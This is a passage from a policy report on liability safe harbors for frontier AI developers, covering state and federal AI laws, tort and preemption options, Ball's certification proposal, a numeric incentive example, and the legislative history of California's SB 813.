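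Another Illinois bill came closer to accepting an outside code directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, combined a liability shield with a duty to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could meet that duty by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

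Even if the program fully substituted for the three state laws, it would protect developers only from suits by state attorneys general, because no one else can enforce those laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The value of that protection therefore depends on how often the three attorneys general decide to sue.

### Federal intervention without a statute

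In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order on AI security. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security and cybersecurity risks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that the government could get access up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

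On June 12, the government went beyond voluntary arrangements. Worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its export powers to forbid the company to let foreign nationals use the model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Lawfare reports that the order forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime, because a developer needs the government's permission to sell a model, though no statute requires this or explains how to get permission.

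The government also has not published the criteria it applies. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the program. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asserts in its plan for federal legislation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

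A certificate would offer little protection against this kind of intervention. Ashby cannot write a code that matches criteria it has never seen. A certificate from a program approved by California would not bind the Commerce Department, and officials who apply no fixed test could block a certified model because of a weakness they had just learned about. The certificate might still have some value as evidence. If Ashby had carefully tested the model's hacking abilities, its results might persuade officials to lift a restriction sooner.

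This is unfortunate for program designers, because federal intervention may be the risk that developers would pay most to avoid. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and the lost sales probably cost the company far more than the largest penalty for a single violation of any of the state laws. To make protection from intervention a reward for certification, the federal government would have to publish its criteria and commit to leaving certified models alone unless new evidence of danger appeared. It might reasonably refuse to make that commitment for a model that could help attack critical infrastructure.

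Congress could also make intervention more predictable for every developer. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, named senior officials could halt a dangerous model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A certified developer could offer its assessment as evidence in its defense, although certification would have no formal legal effect.

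### Negligence and product liability

The three state laws leave ordinary tort claims intact. Courts have decided very little about how those claims apply to frontier developers, as the hospital's suit against Northgate shows.

To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that Northgate owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused the hospital's loss. Northgate could dispute each point. It might deny owing any duty to a hospital it had no dealings with. It could say that its safeguards were as good as any other developer's, and a jury would have no settled professional standard to compare them with. It would also blame the criminal, whose deliberate act came between the model's release and the break-in. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The hospital would answer that Northgate foresaw this misuse,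 since it had built safeguards to prevent it. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the hospital might recover for injured patients but not for canceled appointments.

Product liability law is another possible source of a duty. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, in some states without proof that it was careless. Courts developed the doctrine for physical goods and disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned the app's design. The ruling was preliminary and involved a consumer app, so another court could easily treat a criminal's use of a general-purpose model differently.

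The state transparency laws may make such suits easier to bring, even though they create no new right to sue. Northgate's framework is a public, written account of what it considers adequate care. If Northgate promised in it to monitor suspicious use and then cut the monitoring back, the hospital's lawyers could present the broken promise as evidence of negligence. The California and New York legislatures also declared that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Negligence law uses the same language, but the declaration states the legislatures' aims and imposes no duty itself.

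How much this uncertainty helps a program depends on what developers expect from the courts. A company that fears an unsympathetic jury might do a lot to get protection, while one whose lawyers expect judges to dismiss these suits would do little. Tort law is still the strongest foundation a state has. The $1 million and $3 million limits do not apply to damages, the duty is vague enough that a clear code would help, and a state legislature can change its own tort law without waiting for Congress. But protection from tort claims comes at the expense of injured people, whereas relief from a state penalty costs only the state.

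### Preemption as a reward

Congress can also offer developers preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law. Developers would value being free of state AI rules even if people could still sue them for negligence.

The main attempt at such a bargain in 2026 was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combined federal transparency and audit requirements with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The ban would not have applied to laws of general application, which presumably include negligence law.

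In that draft, preemption would have benefited every developer, regardless of its safeguards. It might have won the industry's support for the bill, but would have given no individual company a reason to behave better. A safe harbor program could make preemption conditional, so that only certified developers were exempt from the state rules. The Illinois clause already works somewhat like this, with the state's consent.

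Relief from the current state laws would help developers only a little. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the laws as substantially harmonized, and a company that has prepared for one has done most of the work for the others. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Preemption would help developers more by blocking laws that states have yet to pass. Bullock expects that as risks grow, states will be able to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026.

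Opponents of the trade object to losing those laws. Bullock fears that the draft would lock in a framework that was good for 2026 but inadequate later, because states have passed AI safety laws far more easily than Congress has. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. Twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, also signed the letter, which was published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

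Opponents also worry about how many other state laws the draft would displace. Bullock, who considers its federal safety provisions the best yet proposed, would accept a trade that replaced only the three frontier laws. But he thinks courts would read "specifically regulating" more broadly and look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state child-safety rule for chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Child-safety advocates would then lose laws they had fought for, and the draft offered them no federal protections in return.

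These objections have influenced Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By December 2026, Trahan had a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would leave stronger state laws in place. The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies to challenge them. If a challenge succeeded, a safe harbor based only on the defeated law would serve no purpose, because developers would no longer face liability under that law.

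A narrower form of preemption would avoid much of the conflict. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that complying with federal law should satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. A program built on this principle would spare certified developers from proving the same thing to several governments. The benefit would be modest, because states could still pass stricter laws that those developers would have to follow.

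## Choosing the legal protection that certified developers get

Shielding developers from tort claims weakens the legal rights of the people they injure, so a program designer has to decide how much of those rights to take away and how much safety to require in return.

### Six forms of protection

The hospital's negligence suit against Northgate would go differently under each of the following, which run roughly from the strongest protection to the weakest:

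1. Immunity. The court dismisses the claim without asking whether Northgate took reasonable care. Legislatures often make an exception for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.
2. An affirmative defense. Its strength depends on what Northgate has to prove. If that is simply that it held a certificate, the defense is almost as good as immunity. If Northgate must prove that it was following the whole code on the day of the break-in, the two sides' experts could argue about it for years.
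3. A rebuttable presumption of due care. The court assumes that Northgate was careful until the hospital shows otherwise.
4. A damages cap. The hospital can win, but the law limits what it recovers or rules out a category such as punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant.
5. Lower penalties. A regulator treats Northgate more leniently, and the hospital's suit continues as before.
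6. A certificate offered merely as evidence. Northgate shows the certificate to the jury, which gives it whatever weight it likes.

The order is only rough. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. With a presumption that plaintiffs overcome 40 percent of the time, Northgate's expected payments are $40 million a year. With a $100 million damages cap instead, they would be $1 million a year.

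In an ordinary negligence case, the hospital already has to prove that Northgate was careless, so a presumption adds little protection unless the law also makes it hard to overcome. A legislature could, for example, require clear and convincing evidence instead of the usual "more likely than not" standard. The presumption also might not help against product liability claims that do not depend on carelessness.

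The weakest option needs no new law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) points out that American courts already consider customs and standards when they judge negligence, but do not treat common practice as conclusive. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping it with a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A jury could likewise find Northgate negligent for leaving out an obvious, cheap safeguard, even if it followed Ashby's code.

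State data breach laws cover most of this range. *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists nine states that limit companies' liability after a breach. Four of them, including Ohio, offer an affirmative defense. Tennessee and Nebraska block class actions unless the company was at least grossly negligent, which is a substantial protection because one customer's loss is often too small to justify a separate lawsuit. Connecticut rules out only punitive damages, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

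The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear power accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. According to Kierans and colleagues, this arrangement should get money to victims quickly, but the cap does not limit the harm itself. Somebody else would have to bear any losses above the cap.

### Ohio's data-security law

If a company suffers a data breach and faces a tort claim that it lacked reasonable security, Ohio's 2018 law lets it defeat the claim by proving that it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program. The program must "reasonably conform" to one of the frameworks named in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework or the international ISO 27000 standards. A small company can have a smaller program, because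 the law takes account of a company's resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

Ohio has no program operator and relies on frameworks that other bodies had already written. A company learns whether it qualified only after a breach, when it has to persuade a court. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth warned in *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* that this may be hard, because many of the frameworks are general and most have no formal certification process. A government-approved certificate could settle the question in advance, which is the main thing a certification program would add to Ohio's approach.

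The state legislature expected the law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others faster, according to Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025). There is little evidence about whether it did. No published ruling seems to have applied the defense, and no study seems to have measured its effect on security. In 2021, lawyers thought some companies might ignore such laws because of the work involved, according to *As States Offer Data Breach 'Safe Harbors,' Not All Companies Are Receptive*, a post by the blogger Dissent. Companies that already followed a federal standard could qualify fairly easily, but rewarding them for existing practices doesn't make anyone safer.

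Utah, Connecticut and Iowa have since passed versions of the law, but the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed similar bills in 2024. The idea's apparent appeal to legislators is not evidence that it works.

Some states that require companies to disclose data breaches make an exception for encrypted data. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that firms invested more in encryption where the law contained this exception. So legal relief can change what companies buy, at least when it depends on one clear measure. Meeting a whole code is harder. Buying encryption also does not guarantee fewer breaches, since it does little to stop a dishonest employee with access to the data.

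The consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse objected in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that the law lets companies avoid compensating victims as long as they take specified steps. It argued that good security depends on current best practice and each business's own needs. Ohio's law partly addresses this by requiring companies to adapt to a revised framework within a year, but victims still lose claims they could otherwise have won.

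### The federal rule on health data

Congress chose a much weaker reward for organizations that handle health records. *Public Law 116-321* (2021) requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether an organization has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least 12 months. If the organization has, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. The law prohibits the department from increasing a fine because an organization lacks these practices. Covington's *HITECH Amendment Provides Some Protection for Covered Entities and Business Associates* (2021) describes the law as less than a complete safe harbor, because the department can still enforce its security rule in full.

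The 12-month condition stops an organization from qualifying by improving its security after an investigation begins. Mintz's *OCR RFI* (2022) adds that the department considers whether the organization has fully implemented the practices, not just adopted and documented them. Northgate would fail such a test if it wrote a policy on monitoring misuse but never hired anyone to do the monitoring. For AI, the 12-month record would have to cover the company's practices as a whole, since a particular model may not be in use that long.

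By August 2021, officials were asking about recognized security practices in their HIPAA inquiries and audits, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). Congress set no formula for the discount these practices earn, so an organization cannot predict how large its discount will be.

The public gives up little under this kind of protection, because it takes no claims away from patients and the department can refuse leniency to an organization that does not deserve it. But a discount on fines can't be worth more than the fines themselves, so it would hardly interest a frontier developer while the maximum state penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

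### Ball's proposal

Ball's 2025 proposal, which Northgate's path through certification followed, would give developers far more protection. Certified developers would have a safe harbor from all tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. A commission would license the private bodies that certify developers.

In the federal version, the commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with appointees of Congress and the president. It would judge applicants mainly on their technical ability to certify developers. It could investigate private bodies and revoke their licenses, but Ball would not give it broad power to make rules, because he worries about political interference and a gradual expansion of its role.

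A certified developer would lose the safe harbor only for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, so one that was merely careless would keep its protection. This is the main change from present law. Ball wants the protection to match the code. If legislators asked certifiers to check for algorithmic bias, he says, they would also have to protect certified developers from civil rights claims, which his safe harbor does not cover.

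Ball also offers two weaker versions of the safe harbor. The first applies only below a damage threshold, though developers might keep a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care above it. The law would have to name a neutral party to value the damage. The second replaces the safe harbor with a presumption covering all tort claims, which Ball thinks might lead some companies to stay out of the program.

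Ball limits the safe harbor to misuse because he sees AI as a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone network. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence is useful for almost everything, so it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. He also expects victims to sue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one.

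Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that third parties cause. Their comparison seems closer to the hospital's case. Northgate built safeguards to block criminal use and was in the best position to maintain them, whereas a phone company does not normally listen to calls and refuse to connect the criminal ones. Ball also acknowledges that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. The phone company analogy therefore supports a liability shield only if the shield comes with a demanding code.

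Ball also criticizes the cost of running the tort system. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, which his proposal lacks. The hospital would have to recover its losses from the criminal, who might never be found.

### The main objections and Ball's replies

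Ball debated the proposal with readers in the comments on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. One reader objected that it rewards good process instead of good outcomes. No code can list every risk, and a company that must pay for bad outcomes has a reason to look for dangers nobody has written down.

Ball replied that the protection could become a presumption for larger harms, or that developers could be retroactively liable for harms serious enough for them to lose their certificates. Retroactive liability would answer much of the objection, but it would make the protection least dependable in the cases developers fear most.

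He doubts that liability makes companies careful about catastrophes. A judgment for a catastrophe would ruin most developers outside the largest technology companies, and he says that firms in other industries tend to ignore risks of that size. This is a good reason not to rely on lawsuits alone, but it also weakens his own proposal, because a company that ignores a risk will not do much to get protection from being sued over it.

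Another reader suggested that insurance might be a more direct solution. Ball answered that insurers do not want to cover AI because nobody can model the risks, and that they will need data from much more real-world use. The reader replied that certifiers would have "the exact same problem". Ball agreed that the science of AI safety was immature, but said it had improved considerably and might be ready by the time a program could start. This is perhaps the most serious objection, because giving developers legal protection in exchange for certification makes sense only if the certificate is a meaningful sign of safety. A certifier may also have less to lose than an insurer from misjudging a risk, since it might lose only a client rather than its own money.

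Readers also asked what would stop a lenient private body from certifying everyone. Ball relied on government oversight and the threat of revocation. He acknowledged that a state would find it very hard to remove protection from every client, so it would do so only if the harm were quite bad. In his view, this makes private bodies especially careful about major harms. It also means they could be lax about smaller ones for years at little risk to themselves.

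One reader imagined a certified startup whose AI agent gives elderly people financial advice and defrauds them of millions. Protecting the startup would be unjust, but if it automatically lost its protection because of the fraud, certification would have removed little of its risk. Ball said the answer would depend on the facts, including whether the developer had deployed the agent itself or sold the model to another company. He thought such a serious failure would probably indicate wrongdoing by the developer. Courts would then have to decide what counts as gross negligence in AI development, so some of the uncertainty Ball wants to remove would return.

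### A worked example

Suppose that one of Northgate's models could contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion. Northgate can spend nothing, $50 million or $150 million a year on preventing it, and it chooses whatever costs it least:

yearly cost = safety spending + chance of the disaster × what Northgate would have to pay

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster each year | Expected harm | Northgate's cost if it pays for all the harm | Northgate's cost if it can pay only $4 billion |
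|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $100 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| $150 million | 0.6% | $60 million | $210 million | $174 million |

If Northgate is fully liable, it spends $50 million. This is also the best choice for society, because spending another $100 million would prevent only $40 million of expected harm.

If Northgate can pay only $4 billion before it goes bankrupt, it spends nothing. Victims would bear the remaining $6 billion, so Northgate leaves it out of its calculation. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what it owes.

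A liability shield can help here. Suppose Ashby certifies Northgate only if it spends the $50 million, charges a $5 million fee, and the certificate blocks every claim. Northgate now pays $55 million instead of an expected $80 million in damages, so it joins, and the chance of disaster falls from 2 percent to 1 percent. Victims of a disaster would get nothing instead of $4 billion, but their expected uncompensated loss still falls from $120 million a year to $100 million because a disaster is half as likely.

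However, the shield improves safety only in a narrow range of cases. A company that could pay more than $5 billion would spend the $50 million anyway, so the shield would save it money and leave victims without compensation, without making anyone safer. A company that could pay less than $2.75 billion would not join, because it has less than $55 million a year to lose. The range depends on the figures, but in general the shield improves safety only when liability is too weak to make the developer careful and still strong enough for relief from it to be worth the price. The biggest technology companies could pay for a $10 billion disaster, so a shield would be useful for them only against much larger ones.

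Other rewards could bring in the companies at the bottom of the range. Arbel proposes tax credits for customers who buy certified AI, and priority in government purchasing. The shield would save $40 million a year for a company that could pay $2 billion, so the company would join if these other rewards were worth more than another $15 million. Taxpayers would fund them, but victims' compensation would not fall any further.

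Negligence law could in principle achieve the same result without a program. If courts reliably excused developers that had spent $50 million and held liable those that had not, even the company with $4 billion would spend the $50 million. Certification therefore justifies the public giving up its claims only if it sets the right level of care more clearly or more accurately than juries would.

A certificate with no safety requirements makes matters worse. Suppose that Northgate can pay damages in full, but its certificate creates a presumption in its favor that plaintiffs overcome only 40 percent of the time, however much it spends on safety. Its expected damages fall by 60 percent, so spending nothing on safety now costs it $80 million a year, while spending $50 million costs it $90 million in total, before the fee. Northgate therefore stops spending the $50 million it would have spent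 without the certificate, and the chance of disaster doubles. NTIA quotes a warning about "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to escape liability.

The presumption does less damage if the developer's actual conduct affects the outcome. If plaintiffs won 40 percent of the time against a company that spent nothing, but less than 30 percent against one that spent $50 million, Northgate would again find it cheaper to spend the money. Judges should therefore let plaintiffs see the assessor's files and the developer's internal records, so that juries can tell whether the company was careful.

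A program can also require too much spending. Iowa's data-breach law requires a company to spend at least as much on security as its "maximum probable loss", the possible damage multiplied by its probability. Only the $150 million option of Northgate's three would meet such a test, because spending $50 million still leaves $100 million of expected harm. Certification would then cost $155 million including the fee, while a fully liable Northgate could stay out of the program and pay $150 million. Quinn Emanuel expects the spending rule to make Iowa's law much less useful to companies.

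### When the code falls behind

A code that sets the right level of care today may soon be out of date. Suppose Northgate meets the $50 million standard, and researchers then invent a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the remaining 1 percent risk. The safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected harm each year, so Northgate would buy it at once if it were fully liable. With immunity, it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard until the code required it.

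Weaker protection preserves some of the incentive to buy the safeguard. If plaintiffs could still win 40 percent of the time, the safeguard would save Northgate $20 million a year, twice its $10 million cost. If they won only 10 percent of the time, it would save $5 million, and Northgate would not buy it.

Ohio gives companies one year to catch up with a revised framework and Connecticut gives them six months, but these deadlines help only after a revision. Utah's law is more useful because it can apply before then. According to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws that Provide Affirmative Defenses* (2024), a company loses its defense if it had actual notice of a threat to personal information and did not take known remedial steps within a reasonable time. A similar rule for AI would give Northgate a reason to buy the new safeguard if it knew about the weakness.

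Utah also provides that a risk assessment does not count as notice, presumably so that companies can look for problems without creating evidence against themselves. Copying that exception for frontier AI would probably be a mistake. Developers learn about many of their models' dangers from their own assessments, so the exception would excuse them from acting on much of what they know. A better rule might give the developer a short period to respond to what it finds before its protection lapses.

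### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out reputation. Under the lenient presumption, Northgate would spend the $50 million after all if a disaster would also cost it more than $1 billion in lost business. Ball thinks AI companies will depend heavily on their reputations with corporate customers. Data breaches give some reason for doubt. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no evidence that a large breach reduced a US retailer's revenue. An AI disaster would presumably attract more attention, but customers with few alternatives might stay anyway.

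It also leaves out insurance. If the law made Northgate insure itself for the full $10 billion, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, Northgate would face the same incentives as a company that could pay in full. Victims would also receive compensation, which they would not under a shield. Finding an insurer would be difficult. One of Ball's readers suggested that wealthy investors who consider AI risks low could put part of their fortunes in escrow to cover the liability.

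A victim may not be able to prove that an AI model caused the harm. If plaintiffs could prove it less than half the time, Northgate would spend nothing on safety, even if it had no shield and could pay every claim. This strengthens the case for rewarding precautions directly. It also makes protection less valuable to Northgate, which would no longer pay $55 million a year to become certified if plaintiffs could prove causation less than about 27 percent of the time.

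Courts cannot compensate some harms. The example puts the harm from the disaster at $10 billion, but money cannot help people who have died, and a large enough catastrophe could leave no company to sue. If Northgate has $4 billion and sees a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to such a catastrophe, protection from the resulting lawsuits is worth at most $4 million a year to it, which is less than Ashby's fee. A legislature that wants precautions against harms on that scale would probably have to require them.

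## How California's safe harbor bill lost its liability protection

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. In March he replaced the whole text with a safe harbor program for AI. Legislators then rewrote the bill several more times. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provides for private assessors but does not shield developers from lawsuits. The table compares the main versions, based on the texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

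| Version | Who would approve the private operator | What the operator would do | Effect on an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify that developers take "heightened care" | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certify specific models and applications | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until contrary evidence appears |
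| January 2026 | A new standards commission | Certify specific models and applications | None |
| July 2026 | A new standards commission | Assess whether systems go well beyond the legal minimum | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Assess the risks that systems pose | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

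### What the first version offered

Under the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated MROs for three years at a time. Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The plan also had to specify which model updates would require a new certificate. Once designated, the MRO would apply its own plan. The bill did not define "heightened care", which sounds more demanding than the reasonable care that negligence law requires.

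In return, a certificate would have defeated any claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. This went further than Ball's proposal, because it would have protected even a reckless developer. It would also have protected more companies, because the defense covered both the developer that trained a certified model and any business that used it.

### The Judiciary Committee's objections

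The California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025. Its hearing analysis called independent assessment a strong policy aim but objected to rewarding it with liability protection. In the analysis's self-driving example, a certificate would have blocked the lawsuit by the pedestrian's family. It could also have blocked a suit over a chatbot that encouraged someone to commit suicide, although another bill then before the legislature would have given the victim's family a right to sue.

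The committee also suggested that a developer, once certified, would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and that a company using the model might avoid looking so that nobody could later accuse it of causing harm intentionally. The second incentive may be weaker than the committee suggested, because if the car company in the committee's example was safe from liability despite noticing the faults, it had little reason to avoid looking for them.

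The committee contrasted SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have set a minimum that developers of powerful models had to meet. The committee thought SB 813 set a ceiling instead, because a developer that had done enough to stay certified would gain nothing by doing more.

The other objections concerned the operators. If competition for clients did lead MROs to lower their standards, the bill gave the Attorney General few ways to stop them:

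- The Attorney General could not change an applicant's plan.
- The Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO. A coalition of technology and children's groups pointed out that this seemed to apply even if no applicant met the requirements.
- Each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry, including its board and funding, and report the results.
- The Attorney General could revoke a designation if the plan was "materially" misleading, if the MRO "systematically" failed to follow it, or if a certified model caused "significant" harm. Lesser failures might not be enough, and the bill contained no milder penalty.

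Fathom's position made these gaps look worse. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the organization that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. It told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs, and that it was one of them. The coalition was not sure that any other organization in the country could qualify. If Fathom had been the only applicant, the Attorney General would have had to designate it and accept its plan as written. Fathom would then have decided what developers had to do to avoid being sued. It might have set demanding standards, but if it had not, the state could have done little to raise them.

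### The supporters' reply and the April amendments

A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government leaders. According to the bill's findings, reducing the risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and promote heightened care. Both arguments depend on the operators' standards being good. The committee and the consumer groups were asking what would happen if the standards were not good, and the supporters' letter did not address that.

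McNerney responded partly by amending the bill. The amended version would have the Attorney General set minimum requirements for MROs' plans and write conflict-of-interest rules, including rules requiring MROs to disclose their donors and certification revenue. It also replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that only developers could use, so the company running the self-driving cars would have lost all its protection.

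The developer would not have kept much protection either. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption", which is a low bar. Evidence strong enough for the hospital to win an ordinary negligence case against Northgate, such as records showing that Northgate had cut back its monitoring, would probably overcome the presumption too. The shield had therefore lost most of its value by May 2025, several months before legislators removed it.

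The committee approved the amended bill 10–0, so its members were apparently willing to accept a weak presumption. The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. That committee warned that the Department of Justice might need significant money to designate MROs and that the presumption could make trials more complex, with staff costs of about $10,500 for each day in court. It held the bill back on May 23. The official history doesn't include a reason, so it is unclear whether cost or the liability dispute mattered more.

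### Why business groups also opposed it

The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill in April 2025, despite its liability shield. No frontier developer registered a position under its own name. The only registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals.

The Chamber of Commerce argued that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose operators. It also complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning. TechNet wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, as the state's motor vehicle department had done.

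Both groups also objected that the bill kept industry out of the MROs. They said operators without industry experience might write standards that companies could not apply. Consumer groups had nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill did too little to keep operators independent. McNerney could not fully satisfy both sides, because making the operators more independent would probably have strengthened the business groups' objection.

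The businesses' opposition also suggests that they placed limited value on the legal protection, since few of the companies that stood to gain from it were prepared to defend it. They may have expected to win most lawsuits anyway, or feared that customers and courts would come to expect the certificate even though it was voluntary.

### The bill returns without the shield

McNerney revived the bill on January 5, 2026. In the new version, a California AI Standards and Safety Commission would take over the Attorney General's role, and the MROs became IVOs. They would still certify models, but certification would no longer affect lawsuits. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), written for senators before their vote, describes the new structure but does not explain why the presumption was removed. The Judiciary Committee's objections are the most likely reason, though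 nothing in the official record confirms it. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27.

TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", although it had opposed the earlier version, in which the liability shield was the clearest incentive. Fathom argued that private standards already worked well in other fields, citing the board that writes American accounting rules, NIST's cybersecurity framework, and LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings. But companies follow these standards for different reasons. Listed companies have to follow the accounting rules, and Ohio gives companies that follow the NIST framework a defense against lawsuits. Only LEED relies mostly on its label's appeal to customers and investors, so it is the closest comparison to an IVO's assessment without a shield.

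By June, the bill no longer provided for certificates. The commission would instead publish two tiers of voluntary standards for AI systems. A minimum compliance standard would help auditors check whether a system met California law. An advanced safety standard would identify systems that did substantially better, and only IVOs would be qualified to apply it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs as "super-auditors". McNerney was now working with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 would create a public registry of AI auditors. The philanthropic organization Omidyar Network (2026) supported the two bills as complementary.

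The remaining opponents doubted the commission could do its job. The Chamber of Commerce said no seven people could know enough to judge AI standards in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. TechNet warned that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar programs, so companies might face conflicting definitions of best practice.

The state's Department of Technology feared that the commission would duplicate work the department already had to do under SB 53. The Assembly Appropriations Committee said the program would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and noted that the agency responsible for the program had opened only that July.

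On August 24, McNerney dropped the commission and both tiers of standards. The Government Operations Agency would set the requirements for IVOs. That version barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed, but amendments two days later replaced the ban with a rule that allows companies to pay their assessors.

The Assembly passed the final bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day with no votes against. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the Senate's total as 37–0 in the bill's history and 39–0 in the roll call. The final Senate analysis lists Fathom, Anthropic and the AI safety group Encode as supporters, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, as the only opponent.

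### What the enacted law requires

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and selection criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. To help identify suitable standards, the agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which partly addresses the business groups' complaint about being left out. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature.

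If Ashby applied to become an IVO, it would send the agency its qualifications and the tests and metrics it planned to use. The agency would consider whether Ashby could assess a system's risks, had enough technical experts and could manage its conflicts of interest. Unlike the first version, the law does not require the agency to designate anyone. It sets no date for the first designation and no fixed term for designations.

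The rules on independence allow Northgate to pay Ashby at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on whether Northgate passes. Ashby also cannot depend on Northgate for its operations or management, and Northgate cannot control Ashby's conclusions. Even under these rules, Ashby could still worry that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report.

When the agency designs its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, it must consider six kinds of failure:

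1. not following appropriate standards;
2. material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures;
3. conflicts of interest that impair its independence;
4. inadequate documentation;
5. conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence;
6. lapses in cybersecurity.

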